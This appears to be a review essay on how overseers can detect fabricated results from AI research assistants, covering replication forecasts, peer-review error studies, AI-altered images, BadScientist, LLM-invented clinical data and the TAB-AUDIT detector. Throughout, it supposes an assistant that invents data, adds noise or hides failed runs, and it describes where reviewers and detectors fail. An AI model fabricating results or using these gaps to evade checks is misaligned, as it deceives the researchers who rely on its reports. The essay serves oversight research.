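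*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what an overseer of AI research assistants needs, because it studies machine-learning experiments. AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight tasks. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the code, its current score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Performance depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. Bansal and colleagues didn't test human experts, so their study doesn't show whether people would do better.

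All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. A reviewer who used these predictions as the limit of what is plausible would flag many real improvements as suspicious. The bias may differ in other fields, since Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models overestimated effects in social science experiments.

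### Why failure to replicate is not fabrication

None of these studies asked people to distinguish fabricated results from honest ones, so the markets' 73% accuracy is weak evidence of how well experts would detect fabrication. Honest findings often fail to replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the effects had a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The researchers expected some decline because they had repeated only positive results. Studies are more likely to give a positive result when luck has exaggerated the effect, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next study. *Score* (2026), a summary of the same project, adds three other explanations: honest mistakes, incomplete descriptions of methods and small differences in procedure. Even well-powered replications miss some real effects.

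Fabricated findings can also replicate. Mendel's ratios hold up well, even if his counts were falsified. Likewise, if an AI assistant invented data to match a well-established effect, other researchers could confirm its finding even though it never did the experiment.

The same cue can suggest both that a finding will replicate and that it was fabricated. Findings with strong evidence and large effects are more likely to replicate, but effects were also larger in the retracted articles that Crone examined and in the data that Hartgerink's volunteers invented. If an assistant fabricated a large effect with a p-value of 0.0001, the result would easily pass the p-value rule. A reviewer who has learned to distrust weak and surprising findings may be especially likely to accept a fabricated result that is strong and expected.

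### Experts compared with written rules

Kahneman and Klein recount that in 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing expert judgement with simple formulas. In almost every study, the formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence better than the experts did, although the formulas used only part of the information the experts had. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found that formulas did better in 63 and experts in eight, with no clear difference in the other 65.

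Much of the advantage formulas have over experts comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighed the same evidence the same way every time. Research reviewers might benefit similarly from listing the signs they look for and checking every paper for all of them, though nobody in this literature tested that on fabricated results.

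Statistical rules have outperformed human judgment less consistently in replication forecasting. Altmejd and colleagues trained a statistical model on 131 replications, and it correctly predicted 71% of the 21 outcomes in a later project. That project's prediction market was more accurate, with an average error of 0.30 compared with the model's 0.43. The model had been slightly more accurate than the market on an earlier set of 55 findings.

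Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran markets on whether 30 findings would replicate, using trading programs trained on earlier replications. Without human traders, the programs gave every finding a more than 50% chance of replicating. Seventeen did replicate, so the programs were right 57% of the time, but that cut-off did not separate the findings that replicated from those that didn't.

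A rule also needs past cases that resemble the new ones. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a competition for automated forecasts, scored by their average squared error. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25, but all 15 in the second round did, after seeing the first round's outcomes. The third round used health research instead of the earlier mix of social science, and only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25. That round had just 41 findings, so chance may explain part of the drop, but the teams' forecasts were also too high for the findings they rated most likely to replicate.

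Kahneman and Klein conclude that rules do best when cues are too weak for people to use consistently, or when a task is so predictable that people fail mainly because their attention lapses. GRIM and statcheck perform tasks of the second kind. Experts are more useful when a case is new, because they can notice that it fits no familiar pattern, as Schwartz did when he recognised a faked plot. Combining rules with expert judgment carries a risk, because people who supervise an automatic system tend to become less watchful.

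### Turning intuition into a check

An expert can write down some intuitions before seeing the result, most simply as an expected range. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that a change to a training method will improve accuracy by between 0 and 3 percentage points. If the assistant reports 9 points, the researcher has a reason to investigate that doesn't depend on how convincing the report is. The researcher's ranges also need to be checked against verified results. If only 60 of 100 verified results fall inside the 90% ranges, the ranges are too narrow and will cause many false alarms.

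A known scaling law gives a more precise expectation. In machine learning, error often falls by a roughly constant factor each time the amount of training data doubles:

error = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants estimated from earlier runs. If the error was 20%, 16% and 12.8% in three runs, each with twice as much data as the last, the next should be about 10.2%. An error of 6% would need an explanation, and so would a long series of small experiments that matched the curve to the last decimal place, because each result should have some noise of its own.

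Other intuitions work better when turned into a required check, such as repeating the analysis independently. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reanalyse data from published studies. Among the studies that people had also reanalysed, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% and people in 83%. The model came within 0.05 of the original effect size in only 40% of studies, and people in 28%. A different effect size is therefore weak evidence of misconduct. Agreement is also limited evidence that a result is sound, because repeating a correct analysis of invented data will give the same answer.

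People who oversee AI research can also create the feedback that reviewers of human science usually lack, because rerunning an AI assistant's experiment may take hours rather than years. But they need to rerun some results that looked fine to estimate how many errors they missed. Suppose a reviewer flags 50 of 1,000 results, and reruns show that 20 of the 50 are wrong. If the reviewer also reruns 50 of the other 950 at random and finds five wrong, then about 95 of the 950 are probably wrong, and the reviewer flagged only about one in six of all the wrong results.

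### Fluent prose and tidy figures

Many reviewers learned their habits on papers written by people, where clear prose, neat figures and complete references took effort. A careless researcher was less likely to make that effort, so polish was some evidence of care. An AI assistant can produce the same polish whether or not it ran the experiment.

Suppose that 80% of careful studies and 40% of careless ones used to be well written. Good writing would then double the odds that a study was careful, a likelihood ratio of 2. If AI assistants make 98% of both kinds well written, the ratio falls to 1 and reviewers can no longer use good writing to judge whether a study was careful.

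These numbers are invented, and none of the forecasting studies measured how AI has changed the value of polish. Altmejd and colleagues come closest. Longer papers replicated less often in their data, but they warn that length would stop being informative if researchers shortened their papers to look more reliable without improving the science. The drop in the third round of the replication competition also suggests that cues learned on one kind of research can be less reliable on another.

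It is also a reasonable conjecture that polish will mislead reviewers. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence depends on how well a story fits together. If so, a fluent report whose text, tables and figures all agree should inspire more trust than it deserves. Some cues might even mean the opposite of what they mean in human papers, just as a few of the signs of infection that the nurses used were the opposite of those in adults. A reviewer trained on human papers could then misread them. A report with no failed runs or abandoned ideas might once have suggested a skilled experimenter, but from an AI assistant it may mean that the failures were left out.

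Cues that depend on events outside the report should last longer. An assistant can improve its prose without doing more work, but a rerun will give the reported score only if the code produces it. Irregular data are a less durable cue, because an assistant can add random noise, as in the Agents4Science submission.

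## What reviewers catch when they read only the paper

Peer reviewers usually see only the written report. To test how much they notice, medical journals have sent them manuscripts with deliberate errors and counted how many of the errors they reported. Most of the errors were flaws in methods and reasoning, so these experiments measure how carefully reviewers read rather than how well they spot invented data.

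### Errors planted in manuscripts

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote up an imaginary trial of a migraine drug and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript. The 203 reviewers who responded found about a third of the major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for the few who recommended acceptance.

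Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped. Some reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and their results were similar, so the artificial setting probably didn't cause the low average.

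The largest experiment gave similar results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) studied 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each received three papers with nine major and five minor errors apiece, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, which more than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported.

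These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. Journals also use several reviewers. If three people each find 29% of the errors, and do so independently, the share that at least one of them finds is:

1 − 0.71³ = 64%

In practice, reviewers tend to find the same errors. Suppose three of the nine errors are easy, so that each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing each one, but only a 13% chance of noticing each of the other six. One reviewer will still find 2.58 on average, but three reviewers together will find about 4.9 of the nine, or 54%. They will catch nearly all the easy errors and miss two thirds of the hard ones.

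If Bowkis and colleagues are right about the effect of training on human approval, an AI assistant's papers will contain mostly the hard kind.

### The effect of training

Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helps by giving some reviewers a face-to-face course and others a package to study alone. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, while the untrained group found 2.13, but this advantage was gone six months later.

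Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). Rejection was reasonable, but because every paper in the experiment was flawed, the trial can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling bad papers from good ones or just harsher.

Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned some new reviewers at an emergency medicine journal to work with an experienced reviewer on their first three reviews. The mentored reviewers wrote no better reviews than new reviewers who received only written guidance. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training, though the trials' results varied widely and many participants dropped out.

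Those four trials measured the overall quality of each review. None included training in looking for suspiciously clean results, and such training might work better than general advice on reviewing.

### Biomedical images altered by AI

Images made with AI give reviewers even fewer clues. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two common types, Western blots and photographs of tumours that researchers had grown under the skin of laboratory animals. Western blots show proteins as dark bands, and a darker band usually means more of the protein.

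The researchers used OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 genuine images from 16 published studies. Each altered image kept the look of the original but appeared to show a reversed or different result, such as a protein increasing instead of decreasing. Each one took about five to ten attempts, and the researchers discarded the failures.

Twenty-four researchers with PhDs and more than five years' experience judged whether images were genuine. All were active peer reviewers who knew these kinds of image well, but they had no training in detecting fakes. Their average accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

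Reviewers flagged 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 1, so a flagged image was no more likely to be altered than an unflagged one.

Two of the three commercial detectors did better than the experts, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.73. The third had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. All three companies designed their products mainly for ordinary pictures.

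Luo, Tang and colleagues removed the failed forgeries, so they measured only how well people detect successful ones. That is a fair test of a patient forger, who would also keep trying, but it doesn't show how often a first attempt would pass. The results cover only two types of image, and the experts judged the images without the rest of a paper for comparison.

A detector can also score well on one measure but be of little use in practice. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 western blots made with ChatGPT 4 and 48 genuine ones. The most sensitive detector caught 46 of the fakes but also flagged 22 of the genuine blots, so it was only 2.1 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine blot (its likelihood ratio). If 2% of the blots a journal received were fake, only about 4% of those this detector flagged would be fake.

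Luo, Tang and colleagues suggest that journals ask for the original uncropped images and check the data stored in each file. They also advise reviewers to look less for signs of editing and more for biological mistakes, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grows impossibly fast. They didn't test whether this advice helps, but a reviewer's knowledge of biology might be more useful for checking an image's content than for judging its appearance.

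### Papers written without any experiments

In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers that had no research behind them. GPT-5 wrote the papers on 25 machine-learning topics, making up the results and drawing figures from them. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, reading each one once, and could not run code. No human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show how often people would have accepted these papers.

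To set a pass mark for the AI reviewers' scores, Jiang and colleagues had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that accepted 31.7% of papers. A pass mark of 7 for the average score came closest to that acceptance rate. They also used a lower mark of 6.67, because human reviewers had accepted at least half of the papers with that score or higher.

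The paper writer used five ways to make its work look convincing, first separately and then together. It wrote four papers on every topic for each approach.

| Approach | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choosing favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Adding elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
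| Polishing the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hiding a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The most successful approach was to claim improvements so large that they should make a reviewer suspicious. These papers raised more concerns than those using any other single approach, but they also passed the higher mark about twice as often as real submissions did.

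Jiang and colleagues didn't include invented papers that used none of the five approaches, so the table ranks the approaches without showing how much each one added. The comparison with real papers is also approximate, because they used only 200 of them to set the pass mark, and the pass mark's true acceptance rate could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower than measured.

When Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) presented the study at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the published abstract put the highest acceptance rate at 18% instead of 82%. The preprint's tables support 82%, and the lowest acceptance rate in them is 28%. Since 18% and 82% add up to 100%, someone may have confused acceptance with rejection, but the abstract contains no explanation.

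### Concerns that don't change the verdict

The AI reviewers often accepted papers they had flagged for possible fabrication. Depending on the approach, o3 raised an integrity concern about 26% to 51% of the papers, and still gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of those it flagged. o4-mini passed at least half of the papers it flagged, and all of them for three approaches, but it flagged so few that each of these figures is based on only a handful of papers.

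Human reviewers seem to match their recommendations to their concerns more consistently, since reviewers in Baxt and colleagues' experiment who found more errors were also more likely to recommend rejection. The procedure in *BadScientist* did not tie a reviewer's score to the concerns raised, so an editor who looked only at the average score would not learn that a reviewer had suspected fabrication.

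Using several AI reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging reduces random error. If M reviewers score a paper independently, each with variance σ² on a scale from a to b, and their expected score is a distance γ from the pass mark, the chance that the panel's decision differs from the one its expected score implies is at most:

exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

The bound shrinks quickly as M grows, but it measures agreement with the reviewers' expected score, not with the truth. If all the models overrate a polished paper by two points, averaging 100 of them gives a precise score that is still two points too high.

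Models from the same company may also make similar random errors. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If σ² is the variance of one reviewer's score, the average of three reviewers' scores has a variance of σ²/3 when the scores are independent, but 2σ²/3 when the correlation between them is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more reviewers cannot bring the variance below σ²/2.

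### Asking AI reviewers to look for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to check for fabrication, either as part of a normal review or as their only task. The test used 50 invented papers and 50 real ICLR submissions.

| Reviewer and task | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
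| o4-mini, review and check | 0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review and check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

Someone who guessed on 100 papers would typically score within about 5 points of 50%, so only the 67% score is clearly better than chance. Even so, o3 is only 1.8 times as likely to flag an invented paper as a real one. Among 1,000 submissions with 20 invented papers, it would flag about 16 of the invented ones and 440 of the others. Some of the real submissions may have had problems of their own, so the true false alarm rate may be lower.

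The instruction to check for fabrication raised the share of papers that drew a concern from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share accepted at the higher mark from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues give these figures for real and invented papers together, so the increase in acceptances may have come partly from real papers.

They recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrules the flag. This would stop an average score from hiding a concern, but at o3's false alarm rate, senior reviewers would have to look at nearly half of all genuine submissions.

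In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) ran a version of the planted-error experiments on AI reviewers. They altered papers so that the results, interpretations and claims were no longer consistent with one another. These flaws had no significant effect on the reviews across a range of AI reviewing methods.

The models in *BadScientist* date from 2025. Newer ones may well be better at detecting invented papers, but the text of a carefully invented paper can still contain no sign of the fabrication.

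### References that do not exist

A reviewer can check mechanically whether a paper's references exist by searching a bibliographic database for each title and its authors. Language models sometimes invent references, and many of these references get through peer review. ACL said in a 2026 statement that reviewers had found many in submissions to its conference, which led to rejections, but that its final checks still found over 100 accepted papers citing literature that doesn't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports 300 papers with invented references at ACL conferences. A person should confirm each failed search, because the work may be missing from the database or its title may be mistyped in the paper. A confirmed case shows that nobody checked the reference list properly, which is a good reason to check the results too, but it doesn't show that the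 results are invented. This check may also become less useful, since an AI assistant with database access can run the same search before submitting the paper.

### When research and review adapt to each other

These experiments all measure reviewers at one moment, but authors learn what gets accepted, and reviewers respond to the number and kind of papers they receive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this process mathematically in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. To show the scale of reviewing, they note that ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and needed 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper.

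In the model, each author chooses between acceptance-oriented work, tailored to whatever reviewers reward, and exploratory work, done in pursuit of a contribution that reviewers may not recognise. Each reviewer chooses between checking the important claims carefully and relying on signs of merit that are quick to check, such as polish. Liu and colleagues call the second option proxy assessment. People and AI systems can each make any of these choices.

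Let y be the share of reviews that use proxy assessment. An author's gain from choosing acceptance-oriented work instead of exploratory work is:

(cost of exploratory work − cost of acceptance-oriented work) + B × [(1 − y)Δ_C + yΔ_M]

B is the value of an acceptance to the author. Δ_C is how much more likely acceptance-oriented work is to be accepted under careful review, and Δ_M is the same difference under proxy assessment.

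Now let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work. A reviewer's gain from choosing proxy assessment is:

s × (L₀ + ℓx) − v

Here s is the effort saved per unit of workload, L₀ is the basic workload, ℓ is the extra workload that acceptance-oriented papers create, and v is what careful review is worth to the reviewer personally. The model assumes that people gradually copy whichever choice brings the greater benefit.

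Suppose, using invented numbers, that an acceptance is worth 10 units of effort to an author. Exploratory work takes 2 units and acceptance-oriented work takes 1.5. Careful reviewers accept 40% of exploratory papers and 20% of acceptance-oriented ones, while proxy reviewers accept 30% of exploratory papers and 60% of acceptance-oriented ones. Authors then do better with acceptance-oriented work when proxy reviewers write more than 30% of reviews.

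If s, L₀ and ℓ are all 1 and v is 1.5 for reviewers, proxy assessment becomes worthwhile once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

If 40% of authors and 20% of reviewers start with the poorer practice, both shares are below these thresholds. Exploratory work and careful review are then more rewarding, so they spread to almost everyone. Under the same rules, the poorer practices spread to almost everyone if both shares start above the thresholds.

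If AI assistants reduce the effort of acceptance-oriented work from 1.5 units to 0.5, the authors' threshold drops from 30% to 10%. With the same starting shares, authors begin to switch to acceptance-oriented work while reviewers are still moving towards careful review. With these numbers, the community ends up with acceptance-oriented work and proxy assessment unless reviewers adapt about nine times as fast as authors.

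The change would persist even if the work again took as much effort as it once did. Once nearly all reviews use proxy assessment, acceptance-oriented work is better rewarded even at its original level of effort, and a single reviewer who returns to careful checking only takes on more effort. Liu and colleagues conclude that partial reforms may fail for this reason.

A large enough reward for careful review can bring back exploratory work. In the example, raising v from 1.5 to above 2 makes careful review worthwhile even when every author does acceptance-oriented work. Proxy assessment then declines, and exploratory work eventually becomes worthwhile again. The reward could stop once both shares were safely below their thresholds, so a temporary reward can have a permanent effect. Liu and colleagues also find that careful audits can reverse the cycle.

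In their model, Liu and colleagues measure scientific value separately from what authors and reviewers gain. They work out when the acceptance-oriented outcome produces less scientific value, rather than assume that it is bad for science. The loss may not show up in the number of published papers.

They describe the model as a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast, and their numbers are illustrative. The model leaves out some features of real conferences, such as a fixed number of places, which would make one author's success reduce another's chances. It also depends on proxy assessment favouring acceptance-oriented work more than careful review does, and on acceptance-oriented work making careful review harder to sustain. People would have to measure both effects.

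*BadScientist* makes the first effect plausible, since AI reviewers gave high scores to papers that looked impressive but had no real research behind them. However, it didn't compare them with careful reviewers. The second effect depends on how journals and conferences respond. More reviewers, or claims that are quicker to verify, could keep the workload down even if the number of papers keeps growing.

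## Studies of data and tables made by language models

Reviewers might catch more invented results if they knew what numbers made up by a language model tend to look like. Researchers have studied this by asking models to invent clinical records, results tables and physical measurements, then comparing them with real ones. Because the models were asked to invent these data, the findings may not fully apply to an AI research assistant that makes up missing results after an experiment fails.

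### The eye-surgery dataset of 2023

In November 2023, a group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare described fake trial results generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. The data covered 300 people with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea, and compared two kinds of corneal transplant. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that the data favored one operation, as the researchers had requested. A real trial with 77 people had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery.

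The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to check whether the data looked authentic. They found that some patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. A genuine group of 300 should have about 60 such ages, give or take 7. The patients' eye test results before surgery were also unrelated to their results afterwards.

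The names and the eye tests probably failed for the same reason. A real patient's name, sex and eyesight are related because they belong to one person. A model that fills in each column separately can make every column plausible without reproducing the relationships between columns.

Matthias Wjst ran his own checks on the same data in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* and counted seven flaws. Besides the names, he noticed that no values were missing, some patient numbers appeared twice, and the eyesight scores took only five different values. The digits within some measurements were unevenly spread. Many patients were exactly 17, as would happen if a program drew ages from a normal curve and raised every value below 17 to 17. Some operations fell on weekends, when hospitals do little planned surgery, whereas a program picking dates at random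 would put about 86 of 300 operations on a Saturday or Sunday.

Unlike *Nature*'s experts, Wjst didn't expect eyesight before and after a transplant to be closely related. He added that it would help to compare the data with a genuine clinical dataset, as Hartgerink also advises for data invented by people.

In a later, larger test, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025), Wjst and some of the original researchers had a newer model, GPT-4o, invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 tests and found signs of fabrication in 103. The signs included names that didn't match the patients' sex (12 tests), first visits at weekends (12), very weak correlations between measurements (12), wrongly calculated ages (9) and repetitive last digits (7). However, some of the datasets passed existing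 statistical checks.

Wilkinson had been less worried. He told Hanson in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* that every GPT dataset he had examined so far was "pretty poor". Andrea Taloni, one of the researchers behind the eye-surgery dataset, warned in the same article that a forger who found a problem could ask the model to fix it. Wilkinson acknowledged the fear that generated datasets would improve, but argued that most people who fabricate data have little skill and wouldn't know what to ask a model for.

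Wilkinson's argument is weaker for AI research assistants, which may be good at statistics. But an assistant that invents data only to finish a task may not refine them to look convincing, so simple flaws like these could remain.

### Patient records with the right averages

More recent data also lack connections between columns, even when each column looks right. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to generate records for 6,166 surgical patients and compared them with those of real patients in Seoul.

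They first described the columns without giving any statistics. About half of the invented patients had diabetes and half needed a blood transfusion during surgery, compared with 10% and 5% of the real ones. The invented heights ran from 150 to 199 cm and averaged 174.5 cm, exactly the midpoint. The averages for age, weight, length of operation and length of stay were also within 1% of the midpoints of their ranges. A program produces data like this when it picks every value in a range with equal probability.

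The body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, shows that the columns were unconnected. It ranged from 11.4, the BMI of a person who is 199 cm tall and weighs 45 kg, to 66.2, the BMI of a person who is 150 cm tall and weighs 149 kg. The data therefore paired roughly the greatest height with the lowest weight, and roughly the lowest height with the greatest weight.

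Barr and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the real averages, spreads and percentages. This time 12 of the 13 columns did not differ significantly from the real data, although one of the 12 was only the case number. The exception was BMI, which the model calculated from height and weight.

The average BMI was close, at 23.6 compared with 23.3. But the published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.2 for the invented patients and only 3.6 for the real ones. A reviewer can use this difference to estimate the correlation between height and weight, r, from summary figures alone:

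(SD of BMI / mean BMI)² ≈ w² + 4h² − 4rwh

Here w and h are the standard deviations of weight and height, each divided by the corresponding mean, and were about 0.19 and 0.05 in both datasets. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.6 for the real patients and about 0 for the invented ones. GPT-4o had reproduced the heights and weights, but its tall patients were, on average, no heavier than its short ones.

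Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues published a similar test of newer models in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (November 2026). They calculated averages, spreads and ranges for the numerical columns in 1,000 real records of hip-fracture patients, and percentages for the other columns. They gave these figures, but not the real correlations, to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and asked each model to generate 1,000 synthetic patient records with clinically plausible relationships between the columns.

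The averages mostly matched the real ones, differing across nine numerical columns by 0.164 standard deviations for GPT, 0.027 for Claude and 0.001 for Gemini. The correlations, three of which are in the table, were much less reliable. Independence is a score for how well a patient manages everyday activities.

| Relationship | Real patients | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
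| Independence at admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

With 1,000 patients, the sampling error of a correlation is only about 0.03, so chance can't explain the larger gaps. In each dataset, 12 to 15 of the 36 correlations had the wrong sign, though this is less serious because many of the real correlations were close to zero.

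A wrong correlation can produce records of patients who could not exist. In Claude's data, the amount of rehabilitation was almost unrelated to the length of stay, and 24 patients received more treatment than their days in hospital allowed. Momosaki and colleagues had set a generous limit of nine units a day, compared with the usual six, and no real patient exceeded it. GPT's data included 44 patients with a combination of fracture and operation that never occurred in the real sample, though the combination is unusual rather than impossible.

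Claude's data were also too orderly. A statistical model trained on them explained 63% of the variation in the invented patients' independence at discharge, compared with 26% for the same kind of model among real patients. When Momosaki and colleagues applied the model trained on Claude's data to real patients, its predictions were less accurate than predicting the average for everyone.

If someone presented Gemini's data as a new study, the close match would be suspicious for a different reason. Like Mendel's ratios, the averages agree with expectation better than chance allows. The averages of two independent samples of 1,000 patients typically differ by about 0.036 standard deviations, but none of Gemini's nine was off by more than 0.002. A reviewer could notice this only by finding the study that the averages came from.

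Each model produced only one dataset, so the results don't show which model is best at this task. Wjst's first flaw, the absence of missing values, can also appear in honest work. Almost half of the otherwise eligible hospital records in this study lacked at least one value, and the researchers removed those records before they began. A team that drops incomplete records should report doing so.

### How TAB-AUDIT scores a table

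Reviewers of machine-learning papers rarely see individual records and must rely on tables of results. The detector in *TAB-AUDIT* (March 2026) uses only these tables. Its developers at Monash University collected 1,215 recent language-technology papers written by people and 1,173 on similar topics written by AI. GPT-4o wrote 976 of the AI papers. GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197, which the developers kept for testing the detector on papers from a newer model.

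Both models worked from the abstracts of real papers, so their tables list plausible tasks, methods and measures. But neither model ran an experiment, and all the results are invented.

The detector first splits each table into two parts. One contains the title, headings and row labels, with a placeholder for every number. The other contains only the numbers, broken into digits, so that 71.6 becomes "7 1 . 6". A separate language model then measures how predictable each part is, using a quantity called perplexity:

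PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of symbols, and pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th symbol given the symbols before it. If it assigns every symbol a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Lower values mean more predictable text.

The mismatch score compares the two parts:

d = PPL(digits) − PPL(wording)

mismatch = sign(d) × ln(1 + |d|)

The logarithm stops a few extreme tables from dominating. For example, if the perplexity is 25 for the digits and 10 for the wording, d is 15 and the mismatch is ln 16, or 2.8. *TAB-AUDIT* reports that the score tends to be higher for fabricated papers. Its explanation is that a language model can easily copy the conventional wording of a results table, while real numbers have irregularities from the experiment that produced them. Comparing two parts of the same table also reduces the effect of the table's topic.

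The detector combines this score with simpler features of the numbers. The table gives averages for human papers, GPT-4o and two smaller models.

| Feature | Human | GPT-4o | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% | 19–21% |
| Rows where one number is the percentage change between two others | 36% | 17% | 15% |
| Numbers equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% | 22–23% |
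| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% | 45–56% |
| Average number of decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8–1.2 |

The first two rows measure what *TAB-AUDIT* calls arithmetic coherence. A real table might give 70.2 for an old method, 72.5 for a new one and a gain of 2.3, which is the difference between them. The other rows measure regularity. Invented numbers repeat more often and tend to improve steadily down a column, while real methods often do better on one task and worse on another.

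Arithmetic coherence may partly reflect the size of the table. A row of three numbers has only three ways for one number to be the sum of two others, but a row of eight has 168, so some will fit by chance. No single feature is strong enough to separate fabricated tables from human ones reliably. Even with the best feature, a randomly chosen fabricated table would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one only about two times in three.

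To score a whole paper, the detector takes the median of each feature across the paper's tables. This limits the effect of a badly extracted table, but one invented table in an otherwise genuine paper may also go unnoticed.

### What the detector may have learned

Using all its features, the detector had an AUC of 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o and 0.883 on papers by GPT-5.2. The practical difference is larger than it looks from these figures. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of human papers, the detector caught 93.3% of GPT-4o's papers but only 21.8% of GPT-5.2's. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore 17 for GPT-4o and 4 for GPT-5.2. If 2% of papers were fabricated, the chance that a flagged paper was one of them would be 26% if GPT-4o had written the fabricated papers and 8% if GPT-5.2 had.

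The mismatch score contributed less than its prominence in *TAB-AUDIT* suggests. On GPT-4o's papers, it alone had an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.79, depending on which language model measured the perplexity. Features of the table's shape, such as its numbers of rows and columns, reached 0.963 without using any of the results. The AI papers all followed a template, so the detector may have learned to recognise the template's layout more than invented numbers.

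People wrote all the genuine papers in the collection and AI wrote all the fabricated ones, so the detector could succeed by recognising AI authorship rather than fabrication. That would be little help to someone overseeing AI research assistants, who needs to know which AI-written reports contain invented results. A better test would use pairs of papers by the same AI system, one reporting a real experiment and one reporting invented results.

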